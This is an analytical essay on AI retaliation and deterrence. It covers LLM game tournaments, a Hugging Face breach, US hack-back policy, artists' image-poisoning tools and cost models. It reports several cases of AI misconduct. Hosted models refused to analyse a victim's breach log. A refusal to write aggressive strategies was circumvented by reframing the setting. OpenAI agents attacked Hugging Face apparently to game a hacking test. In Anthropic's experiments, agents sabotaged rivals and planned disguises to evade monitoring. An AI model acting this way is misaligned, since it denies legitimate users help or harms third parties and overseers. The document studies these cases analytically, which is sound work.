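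Being punitive wasn't a large advantage. In each tournament, the researchers gave players that scored well in one phase more copies in the next. In the tournament with mostly AI models, each model began with four copies. Gemini finished with six, the forgiving Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three.

Gemini did far better in a tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. It grew from two copies to 16 in a population of 24, and GPT-4o-mini died out. But matches this short left little chance to punish anyone, so Gemini won by exploiting its opponents. It cooperated only 2.2% of the time, so its aggression was unprovoked.

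Models can also differ in what they refuse to do. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the same game, some of them aggressive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy when the task involved academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. The team resolved this by changing the setting to commercial engineering. A client might get around an agent's restraint just as easily by describing a reprisal as something else.

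### What happens when users copy the winners

Even if few people want an aggressive agent at first, others may copy them if aggression succeeds. Willis and colleagues simulated this process. They had each model write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then repeated this with two other styles of prompt. Players in populations of 12 drew on these strategies, and each played all the others for 1,000 rounds. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random player. This continued until only one type was left.

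In populations that started with equal numbers of each type, aggression would take over in a third of runs by luck alone. It took over in 4% to 37% of runs, depending on the model, the prompt and whether the game contained random errors. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, aggression would take over in 67% of runs by luck alone, but it did so in 35% to 66%. Aggression was therefore usually a disadvantage, though it still took over in some runs. It generally did better when the researchers randomly reversed 10% of moves, possibly because an aggressive move could then be mistaken for an accident.

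The scores help explain why the starting point matters. With GPT-4o's basic strategies, two cooperative agents averaged 3.00 points a round, while an aggressive agent averaged 2.09 against a cooperative one, so nobody in a cooperative population would gain by becoming aggressive. Against an aggressive agent, another aggressive agent averaged 1.81 and a cooperative one averaged 1.55, so nobody in an aggressive population would gain by becoming cooperative.

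Suppose a large population contains only these two types. If a share *x* of it is aggressive, aggression pays better when

1.81*x* + 2.09(1 − *x*) > 1.55*x* + 3.00(1 − *x*),

which is true once *x* is above about 78%. A few aggressive agents would therefore not start a rush, but a population that had already become very aggressive would tend to stay that way. The trap isn't inevitable. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies before playing, cooperative agents did better than aggressive ones even against aggressive opponents.

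The cooperative strategies mostly followed a version of tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. They cooperated with each other but withdrew cooperation from anyone who cheated, and against GPT-4o's aggressive strategies they cooperated in only 37% of rounds. The simulation suggests that clients have little reason to want an agent that attacks first, but it doesn't show how an agent that didn't respond to cheating at all would have fared.

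Newer models produced a worse result in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games, including a public goods game and one about a shared resource. Simulated users copied the agents of peers who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and everyone's earnings collapsed, while cooperation partly survived in two of the games when groups had only four members.

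Group size probably matters because an agent in a two-player game can answer a cheat by defecting, while an agent that stops contributing in a group of 64 hurts the 62 players who did nothing wrong as much as the one who cheated. The river-level firm has the same problem with its open feed, which may make retaliation against one offender more attractive. But the selfish agents in this simulation were free-riders, so their success isn't evidence that users would copy agents that retaliate.

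The choice of model also matters in simulations like these. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) found that whether cooperation emerged over ten generations depended strongly on which model the agents used. Every agent in a population ran on the same model, whereas real markets will mix models.

Real customers will also be slower to switch agents than simulated ones. Users in the 2026 simulation could see what their peers earned, which customers for AI protection rarely can. The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of changing agents.

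## What have firms and artists done when a protector would not act for them?

Simulated users can change agents freely, but real clients are constrained by budgets, lawyers and habits. Three recent cases show what some clients did when a protector would not do what they needed. Hugging Face, an AI company fighting off an intruder, switched to a different AI model. American businesses that want to strike back at foreign criminals have pressed for permission to do so. Artists whose pictures AI companies used without asking have downloaded software that can damage the companies' models.

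None of these cases involved an AI agent refusing to punish an attacker, so each matches the proliferation argument only in part. News reports rarely cover clients who put up with a restrained protector, so the cases are a poor guide to how often clients switch. They do, however, show what clients look for when they switch.

### Hugging Face and the models that would not help

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. In July 2026 an intruder got into its systems through one of those datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses to run the intruder's code on the machines that processed it. The intruder then collected access credentials and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. An AI system carried out the attack in many thousands of steps. It worked from a large group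 of temporary computing environments and sent its orders through public online services.

The company's AI-based monitoring flagged the break-in. To work out what the intruder had touched, the security team first gave a log of more than 17,000 events to leading models that AI companies run on their own servers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone preparing one.

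So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. By Hugging Face's account, AI agents finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Because the model ran in-house, none of those credentials left the company's systems.

The protectors in this case were the AI companies whose models Hugging Face tried first. Those models refused to analyse the evidence, so Hugging Face switched to one that would. It used the results defensively, to close the hole, rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and report the intrusion to law enforcement, and gave no sign of wanting to strike back. The case is good evidence that a client under attack will switch quickly, but a non-retaliating agent that was willing to read the log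 would have kept Hugging Face as a client.

An AI company could lose clients in the same way if it defined restraint too broadly. A rule against retaliation doesn't require a model to refuse to work with attack code. But a filter that blocks such code regardless of the user's purpose will stop investigators as well as attackers. Loosening the filter for anyone who claims to be a victim would help attackers, who can make the same claim. This is one reason some providers offer special access to verified defenders.

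Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. This resembles hedging in an alliance, because the firm keeps its usual provider and has a substitute ready. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only some months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a firm that installs it for defence also gets much of what it would need for a reprisal. If many firms follow the advice, the means of retaliation could spread among companies that never wanted to retaliate. The proliferation argument doesn't include this route, which begins with a protector that is too cautious about defence. A protector that made threats could cause it just as easily.

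The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and shared its feedback with the providers. Others drew stronger conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He is not a neutral witness, because his business is built around such models and he has opposed restrictions on them.

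Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because it has staff who know open-weight models and computers powerful enough to run them. The river-level firm would probably have neither, and during an attack it might have to wait for its provider or pay a security company.

At first nobody knew who was behind the attack. When Forlini's article appeared on July 20, Delangue still believed that Hugging Face had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. That same day OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report on the incident. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

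A retaliatory agent would have had no good target in those first days. The intruder's computing environments were short-lived, and the public services that carried its orders belonged to other people. It's also hard to see how a threat of punishment would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had not realised that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the agents would have weighed the risk of reprisal against learning more about their test. Better defences could have stopped the agents regardless of their goals.

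### The campaign to hack back

For cybercrime in the United States, the protector is the federal government. It forbids victims to break into their attackers' computers and reserves punishment for itself, but it often can't reach criminals abroad. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) cites "the absence of meaningful consequences" for foreign criminal networks and says American consumers reported more than $20.8 billion in losses in 2025.

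Of the three cases, this one is closest to the proliferation argument, because the complaint is about a lack of punishment. The fact sheet doesn't establish that this lack causes cybercrime, since the White House was defending a new policy and also blamed outdated rules and poor coordination. It does show that the complaint has political influence.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes big businesses that are able to retaliate against cyberattacks, many of them eager to do so. They argue that the government shouldn't exclude them, because they own much of the infrastructure and have intelligence abilities close to those of a state. CSIS doesn't name or count these companies. The river-level firm is not in their position, and small firms may be much less eager to retaliate.

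The US government moved in stages towards giving these companies a role. Its national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain …*). Another law firm, WilmerHale, read the strategy as envisaging partnership with the government, not as inviting companies to hack back (*Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026).

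The memorandum of August 12, 2026 kept to that approach. Its text, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), covers surveillance, in which a company secretly enters a criminal group's systems to collect information, as well as attacks that disrupt or destroy them. A company that wants to take part must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice or Homeland Security department. An operation on behalf of a victim would go roughly like this:

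1. The victim gives information about the attack to a participating company, under a commercial agreement between them.
2. The company proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme.
3. The programme's two directors, one from each department, review the proposal and decide whether to approve it in writing.
4. The company carries out the operation under federal supervision. If it strays outside the approved limits, for example into a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this.

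The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to an armed attack under international law. The two departments may also require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The text leaves that choice to the departments, although some early accounts described the bond as automatic.

A victim gains a way to request a strike through a company, but the company must ask the government, so neither gains the right to strike independently. In Andreoni and Gee's experiment, players who hired the enforcer knew that it would fine the lowest contributor every time. A victim that pays a participating company can't be sure that a strike will follow, and an adversary that expects most proposals to fail has little reason to fear them.

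An approved operation would not always be punishment, either. Destroying a gang's servers before its next attack is largely denial, although the gang also suffers a loss. A rough way to tell denial from punishment is to ask whether the protector would act even if the adversary came to no harm. By that test, the programme covers both.

Bills in Congress would go further. They would let the president license private hackers to disrupt foreign attackers and seize their assets, and the hackers would keep a share, according to the Utah news outlet KSL. Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act in July 2026, with a companion bill from Representative Tim Burchett. Lee's bill takes its name from the government licences that once allowed private ships, called privateers, to capture enemy vessels. The United States has not issued a letter of marque since the War of 1812,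 when President James Madison granted more than 500. KSL adds that many privateers also committed piracy, especially in peacetime, when they had no ships they could legally capture.

Lee's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It had stalled by the time of the memorandum, according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026). An Arizona congressman had introduced similar legislation in 2025.

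| | Memorandum of August 2026 | Lee and Burchett's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies or hackers could do | Spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminals' systems | Disrupt foreign attackers and seize their assets |
| Who controls the targets | Federal directors approve each operation | The president identifies foreign threats and issues licences |
| Reward | Not settled | A share of the assets seized |
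| Foreign governments as targets | Excluded | Not clearly excluded |

### Why few companies have rushed to take part

Many of the industry's objections concern the risks that the client's calculation grouped as *r*: hitting the wrong party, counter-retaliation and legal liability. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told NPR that he didn't want to join. He imagined a company attacking a criminal's data centre and also taking down a hospital's servers. He also doubted that attacking could bring security, because another criminal would always turn up.

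Federal approval wouldn't settle whether a company is liable for hacking back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that anyone harmed by unauthorised access can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act exempts law enforcement agencies, but it's unclear whether the exemption would cover a private company working for one, and Hardy notes that no court has tested this. Most other countries have their own anti-hacking laws, and an American contract gives no immunity from them. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official quoted by NPR, expects operations abroad to break the laws of many of the countries involved.

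Counter-retaliation could be physical. According to CSIS, companies have told policymakers that they fear for their employees' safety, particularly from cartels. CSIS recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI plan how to protect those employees. If an AI agent retaliated, a cartel could threaten the staff of its owner or provider.

The companies would also have to avoid attacking foreign governments. The memorandum excludes groups that belong to a government or work wholly under its direction, and it presumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. But criminal groups often have ties to governments. Russian gangs share people and tools with the security services, and some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. CSIS warns that sorting out such ties could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. If the government relied on the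 presumption to save time, a company could end up attacking a foreign state's hackers.

The law firm Crowell, in *License to Hack*, warns that AI agents doing this work could exceed an operation's approved limits faster than people can supervise them. A company might then lose its bond or be sued for what its agent did. If a company lost a $1 million bond in one operation out of 50, the expected cost would be $20,000 per operation before any damages, and Hardy sees no apparent financial incentive in the programme to offset that cost.

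The directors had until October 11, 2026 to issue operating procedures, without which they can't approve any operation. DiMolfetta reported that officials were still staffing the programme four days later. On October 21, Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, still described it as something the government had recently been told to build. Since then there has been no public sign that the procedures exist or that any company has joined. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because parts of the procedures follow a classified annex, and a company might not want cartels to know it had joined. The directors must report to the White House on the programme by early February 2027.

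The same National Coordination Center has also launched a milder effort, the Threat Disruption Center. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) reports that companies there receive intelligence from investigators and can then pause victims' payments, take down malicious web domains and ban scammers' accounts under their own terms of service. The government still handles prosecutions and court-approved seizures. TRM Labs, the centre's main private partner, built its investigations platform, but this work is separate from the hacking programme and doesn't show that TRM Labs has joined that programme. All of the companies' tasks are forms of denial. Because companies already control the payments and domains, they can act within hours without entering anyone else's computers.

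In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, a prototype that automatically counter-attacks hostile AI agents, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the slow start.

The American debate supports the claim that unpunished attacks make some clients want retaliation, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will acquire the means to retaliate. As far as the public record shows, large companies that could have hacked back have instead asked the government for permission. Some may retaliate and hide it because it is a crime. But if the law holds most of them back, as fear of prison seems to have restrained the alarm owners in Wilke's township, changing the law could matter more than anything an AI protector decides. The reluctance over the memorandum suggests that some companies would hold back even with permission, once they had considered the consequences.

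### Artists who poison their pictures

Artists have gone further than the firms and acquired something like a means of retaliation. Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures, many copied from the web without permission or payment. An artist can ask AI companies not to copy a website, but the companies decide whether to honour the request. Copyright lawsuits take years, and an artist may never learn which company took a particular picture. The protectors here are the courts and the AI companies' own opt-out schemes, and many artists get no help from them in time to matter, though this isn't quite a refusal to act.

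A team at the University of Chicago led by Ben Zhao has offered artists two free tools. Glaze, released in 2023, protects an artist's style by making small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead a model. A realistic charcoal portrait, for example, may register as an abstract painting. Someone who trains a model on the altered pictures to imitate the artist gets the wrong style. This is denial, because it makes the copying fail and does no other harm.

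Nightshade, released in January 2024, is a tool meant to damage image generators that train on the pictures it alters. An altered picture of a cow still looks like a cow to a person, but the model learns from it as though it showed a leather purse. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws purses when users ask for cows. Shan and colleagues (2024) reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and that the damage spread to related concepts. They proposed the tool as a last defence against companies that ignore opt-out requests.

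An artist would have reason to use Glaze even if it did AI companies no harm, because it protects the artist's style from imitation. Nightshade doesn't offer that protection, so artists would have little reason to use it unless it did damage. Its makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that paying artists becomes the better choice, and that they don't aim to break models. This is deterrence by punishment, though they don't call it that.

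Poisoning a picture is an unusual punishment, though, because it avoids several problems with hacking back. The picture sits on the artist's own page and harms only a model that someone trains on it, so the artist doesn't have to identify the culprit or enter anyone's computer. A company with a damaged model will struggle to tell which of thousands of artists to blame, so it can't easily hit back. The punishment is also hard to call off, because the artist can't repair a picture that the company has already copied. By posting the picture, the artist gives up the freedom to back down, which Schelling's victim had to find a way to do.

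Poisoning images can still harm people who had no part in the copying, because anyone who uses the damaged model gets worse pictures. It could also harm a researcher who had the artist's permission to use the images but wasn't told they were poisoned.

A single artist gains very little from using Nightshade. The damage depends on many people poisoning the same kinds of picture, and if it persuades companies to pay for their data, every artist benefits. As with hidden car trackers, a selfish artist would leave the work to others. Yet Zhao told the news site VentureBeat that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Glaze had by then reached about 2.2 million downloads in less than a year. By mid-2025, the two tools had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge.

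The rush to download Nightshade is the best evidence among the three cases that some clients want to punish. Self-interest alone doesn't explain it, so many of these people were probably angry or acting out of solidarity. But the download was free, and the figures don't measure how many people went on to post poisoned pictures. Glaze also had far more downloads by then, though it had been available for much longer. The makers recommend using both tools, so artists didn't have to choose between denial and punishment, and many may have thought of Nightshade as one more layer of protection.

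Later research has cast doubt on how well either tool works. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that people could badly weaken the protection from Glaze and similar tools with simple methods that need little skill, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary software. In *LightShed*, Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise and remove the hidden changes, and it detected Nightshade's with 99.98% accuracy. They presented this as a warning to artists and a reason to build better defences, but an AI company could use the same approach to clean its data.

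A threat like this is much weaker if the company can detect the poison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company needs a million pictures and could license them for $1 each. If it copies them instead, there is a 30% chance that poison will ruin a model that costs $5 million to retrain. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so paying the artists is cheaper. But if the company can check and clean each picture for one cent, copying costs it only $10,000, and the threat has almost no effect on its choice.

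There is no well-documented case of Nightshade damaging a commercial model. A company might not disclose such damage, or might never find its cause. Artists can't easily tell whether their poison has worked, so they have little reason to stop using it even if it doesn't. New detectors also put artists at a disadvantage, because a company can run the latest one over its entire collection, including pictures it copied in 2024, whose protection can no longer be updated.

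## Would many private retaliators be worse than one protector that threatens?

Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days, so a free means of retaliation can spread quickly. Even if retaliatory agents also spread among firms, the proliferation argument still depends on its last premise, that this is worse than if the protector had been willing to make threats itself. Whether it is worse depends mainly on how often a punishment sets off something much larger, and on whether one protector's punishments are less likely to do so than those of many separate clients.

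### Three outcomes for 100 clients

This example uses 100 firms like the river-level firm. The figures are invented, and costs are in thousands of dollars a year. As before, an attack costs its victim 100, and a client with a non-retaliating agent has a 20% chance of being attacked. A retaliatory agent costs 3 and cuts that chance to 8%.

In outcome A, nobody retaliates. The 100 clients suffer 20 attacks, which cost 2,000.

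In outcome B, the protector refuses to punish and 40 clients get retaliatory agents. These clients suffer 3.2 attacks instead of 8. Three quarters of the 4.8 attacks they avoid fall on the other 60 clients, who suffer 15.6 instead of 12. The agents punish all 3.2 attacks, and each agent also has a 5% chance a year of punishing somebody innocent, adding two mistaken punishments. Every punishment does 30 in harm. Each agent also has a 0.1% chance a year of starting an escalation, a conflict that spreads to uninvolved firms and services and does 20,000 in harm.

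In outcome C, the protector threatens attackers on behalf of all 100 clients. Each client's chance of attack falls to 8%, so there are eight attacks. The protector punishes all eight attackers and makes mistakes at the same rate as the private agents, so it also punishes five innocent parties. It has a 1% chance a year of starting the same kind of escalation. The clients already pay for the protector, so they buy no new agents.

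| Yearly cost ($ thousands) | A: nobody retaliates | B: 40 clients arm | C: the protector threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on clients with a threat behind them | 0 | 320 | 800 |
| Attacks on other clients | 2,000 | 1,560 | 0 |
| Punishments | 0 | 156 | 390 |
| Risk of escalation | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| Retaliatory agents | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,956 | 1,390 |

The last premise holds on these figures because B costs more than twice as much as C. B is also worse than A. Attacks cost the clients 120 less than in A, but the agents cost 120, so the clients as a group gain nothing. Punishments and escalation cost another 956, with no offsetting benefit.

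Yet each of the 40 clients gained by arming. An armed client expects to lose 8 to attacks, pays 3 for its agent, and bears 6 in mistakes, counter-retaliation and liability (the *r* of the client's formula). Its total of 17 is less than the 20 it would lose in A, and much less than the 26 that an unarmed client loses in B. But its agent causes about 24 in expected harm through punishments and escalation, of which other people bear 18. They lose another 9 to attacks that the agent diverts to them. If the client had to bear all 24, its total would be about 35 and it would stay unarmed.

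### What the comparison assumes

The protector's advantage depends heavily on its 1% chance of escalation. Its other costs come to 1,190, which is 810 less than A's total. An escalation adds 20,000, so the protector becomes worse than A if the chance of escalation exceeds 4.05%, and worse than B if it exceeds 8.83%.

The 1% figure favors the protector, so its distance from those thresholds is less reassuring than it may look. In B, the agents carry out 5.2 punishments with a combined 4% chance of escalation, or about 0.77% per punishment. In C, the protector carries out 13 punishments with a combined 1% chance, or about 0.077% per punishment. The example therefore assumes that a punishment by the protector is a tenth as likely to lead to escalation as one by an agent. If the protector's punishments were as risky as the agents', its chance of escalation would be 10%, and C's total would rise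 to 3,190, the worst of the three.

C also assumes that the 12 attacks the protector deters disappear. That could happen if the 100 clients were the only targets worth attacking. If three quarters of those attacks moved to firms the protector doesn't cover, as they move between neighbours in B, those firms would lose 900. C would then cost 2,290, which is worse than A but still better than B. The protector's clients wouldn't notice, because the extra attacks would all hit other firms.

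Another assumption is that the protector's threat deters as well as a client's own. Attackers often doubt a threat made on someone else's behalf, and if the threat cut the chance of attack only to 12%, C's total would be 1,910, barely less than the total for doing nothing. Leaving out the harm to guilty attackers makes little difference. It lowers B's total by 96 and C's by 240, and the order stays the same.

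### How often do people strike back?

No data exist on how often AI agents' reprisals escalate. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games in which people who have been punished can punish in return. But in most studies that find punishment increases cooperation, the targets cannot retaliate, according to *Punishment*, a review of the research.

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), students in groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, starting each round with 20 tokens. Players could punish one another, and anyone who had been punished could then pay to reduce the punisher's earnings.

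Groups that stayed together contributed an average of 3.54 tokens when nobody could punish, 14.78 when punishers were safe from reprisal, and 8.37 when those punished could hit back. In the last case, contributions fell from about 12 tokens at the start to about 3.5 by the end. The samples were small, with six groups in which reprisals were possible and three in which punishers were safe.

Players answered only 30% of the 91 punishments in these groups, although about 40% of the replies were harsher than the original punishment. The possibility of reprisal did more damage than the reprisals themselves. Cooperative players punished less often, even though they had more free-riding to punish. Only 30% of punished players contributed more afterwards, compared with 89% in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which nobody could retaliate. One player spent most of his money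 on 77 punishment points without increasing cooperation in his group.

In six of the ten rounds, the groups also earned less than they did without any punishment. When the experimenter reshuffled the groups every round, they earned less in nine of the ten. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), reports the same pattern. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, and groups ended up poorer than if nobody had been able to punish. These results support ranking B below A, but they probably understate the difference, because players in the game without punishment had no defence, whereas a non-retaliating agent still blocks most attacks.

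Ten rounds may be too short a test. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports on a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton that ran for 50 rounds. In the long run, both groups and individuals were better off with punishment, because the gains from cooperation grew and players had to punish less. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise earnings, even in the long run, when people have a fuller range of punishment strategies.

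Fear of reprisal could keep outcome B calmer than the example assumes, since some armed clients would tell their agents to let an attack pass. It would also make their threats less believable, so they would suffer more than 3.2 attacks. A client can solve this problem as Schelling suggested, by handing the decision to an agent that will retaliate regardless. If adversaries do the same, nobody is left to back down. Suppose that each strike draws a reply with probability *s*, and each reply draws another with the same probability. The expected number of strikes in a dispute is then

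1 / (1 − *s*).

If each strike draws a reply 30% of the time, as in Nikiforakis's stable groups, an initial punishment and the replies that follow it total about 1.4 strikes on average. If both sides run agents that reply 90% of the time, the total is ten. Nikiforakis's players couldn't have a feud that long, because he allowed only one reply per round and changed everyone's identifying number between rounds.

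Greater strength doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*). Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no extra benefit, and in some conditions made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. A large AI company therefore can't assume that small adversaries will accept its punishments without retaliating.

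Talking may help. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* found that players contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could take revenge. Firms in the same industry could talk to each other, but a victim and an anonymous gang probably couldn't.

### Does it matter who punishes?

Punishment by a protector could be safer than punishment by a victim if attackers resent it less. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020), in *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, tested whether they do with 96 students. One player could take up to 10 of another player's 30 units. In one condition, the victim could then pay to reduce the taker's earnings. In the other, someone from a different pair could pay to reduce them. Before learning how much they had been punished, takers stated how they would respond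 to every possible level of punishment, so both groups responded to the same set of punishments.

Takers retaliated against victims who punished them in 54.5% of cases and against uninvolved punishers in 32.8%, probably because people suspect victims of acting out of spite. In a separate survey, 77% of respondents called a victim's punishment biased even though it left both players with equal earnings. About half thought it more biased than the same punishment from an outsider.

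On these figures, punishment by an outsider is about 60% as likely to provoke a reprisal, far above the 10% that the three-outcome example assumed. Suppose the same ratio holds for escalation. The protector's chance of starting an escalation is then about 6% a year, and C costs about 2,390, more than A but less than B. The protector therefore does best to refuse to punish as long as few clients respond by arming. Each client that arms adds about 24 to the total cost, so B becomes worse than C once 17 of the 100 have armed. The last premise of the proliferation argument then depends on the earlier premise that clients will switch, and on how many do.

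Nobody knows whether students' small reprisals predict large escalations. The ratio may also make the protector look better than it should, because the outsiders in the experiment had nothing to gain, while the victim pays an AI company. An attacker might therefore see the company as acting on the victim's behalf. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) found that many people retaliate even against neutral third parties who punish them, and that this threat makes third parties much less willing to punish.

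### Agents that mistake a rival for an enemy

Both kinds of retaliator need to know that they were attacked and who did it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents got into a fight even though nobody had attacked anybody.

The researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, each found its work being overwritten. Copies of every model in the study quickly treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's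 so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

Anthropic ran 120 of these fights with each model, and how they ended depended on the model. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. The agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so they weren't simply more peaceful.

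This is direct evidence about AI agents, and it supports the worry that many private retaliators would start needless conflicts. An agent would make the same mistake if it blamed an enemy for an outage caused by another firm's badly configured software. But the agents in the experiment had unusual power over a machine they all shared, and none of them was protecting a client from attack. Separate firms' agents would seldom have such easy access to each other. All three agents in each run were also instances of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Mythos 5 agent could make peace with an older or more aggressive one. In outcome B, some of the 40 clients would probably use cheap, older models.

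Disguise is a particular problem for retaliators because it can lead them to punish the wrong party. The river-level firm's competitor could route its junk queries through an anglers' association and let the firm's agent punish the anglers. An agent that asks other systems for help in tracing an attack may not notice that one of them is giving it false information. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which gave false reports at a set rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have identified the false source by comparing reports. As the rate of false reports rose, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An honest investigation can also go wrong, as when Hugging Face did not know at first that its intruder was a set of agents taking a test.

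Mistakes also weaken the threat. In the first example, the competitor expected to gain $100 from an attack that cost $50 to attempt, and a 5% chance of $2,000 in harm was enough to stop it. Suppose the firm's agent might punish the competitor even when the competitor has done nothing. This could easily happen, because the competitor is the obvious suspect whenever the feed is slow. If *e* is the chance of a wrongful punishment, attacking adds only (5% − *e*) × $2,000 to the harm the competitor expects anyway. When *e* is 2%, attacking adds $60 of expected harm, which is more than the $50 net gain, so the attack still doesn't pay. When *e* is 3%, it adds only $40, so the attack pays.

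A single protector should be better at tracing attackers, because it can compare evidence from all 100 clients. The same addresses might appear in attacks on several of them. In the three-outcome example, halving the protector's mistakes reduces direct harm by only 75. Better tracing would matter more if wrongful punishments are the most likely to escalate. That seems plausible, because an innocent victim has more reason to be outraged and may be a large company or a foreign government.

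### When one protector gets it wrong

A protector that serves everyone can also make the same mistake for everyone. On average it punishes innocent parties five times a year, but if a single false conclusion triggers punishments on behalf of all 100 clients, it could go 19 years without a mistake and then make 100 at once. The average harm from the punishments themselves is still 150 a year, but an innocent company that comes under 100 simultaneous attacks will reasonably think it is at war.

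Agents built on one model often behave alike. When Anthropic had 30 of them start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and then defected together. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system flooded it with requests to get their own jobs done. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

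Private retaliators would not necessarily avoid this. If the 40 armed clients all download the same open-weight model, an attacker that learns how to fool one agent can fool the rest. Using a variety of models protects against correlated error, but neither B nor C guarantees that variety. B could have it if clients bought from different sellers. A protector could have a different model check each proposed punishment, although models trained on similar material may still share mistakes.

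Clients may also be drawn into the protector's conflicts. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes allies as caught between fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment, which means being pulled into a conflict over someone else's interests. A client of a protector that threatens risks entrapment by both the protector and its other clients. If the protector disables a gang's servers after an attack on a bank, the gang may find the river-level firm on the protector's published customer list and attack it in return. Some clients might leave to avoid this, as Sukin's findings on allies suggest.

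Entrapment can also work in the other direction, since a client that feels sure of its protector may neglect its own defences or provoke a rival. Snyder points out that a firm, explicit commitment gives the most leverage over an adversary, while a weak, ambiguous one gives the most leverage over an ally. A protector that wants attackers to believe its threats will therefore find it harder to restrain its clients. It could make its protection conditional on good behaviour, but attackers would then have a reason to test the conditions.

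There is only limited historical evidence for the fear of reckless clients. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have not identified any war that the United States entered to defend an ally that its commitment had emboldened. Concern for America's reputation and a willingness to adopt allies' interests did contribute to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Reputation seems the more relevant concern for an AI company, which might punish an attacker against its better judgement because other clients were watching. Snyder gives the example of Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, who understood that Germany felt encircled but could do little to reassure it because he feared losing Russia and France.

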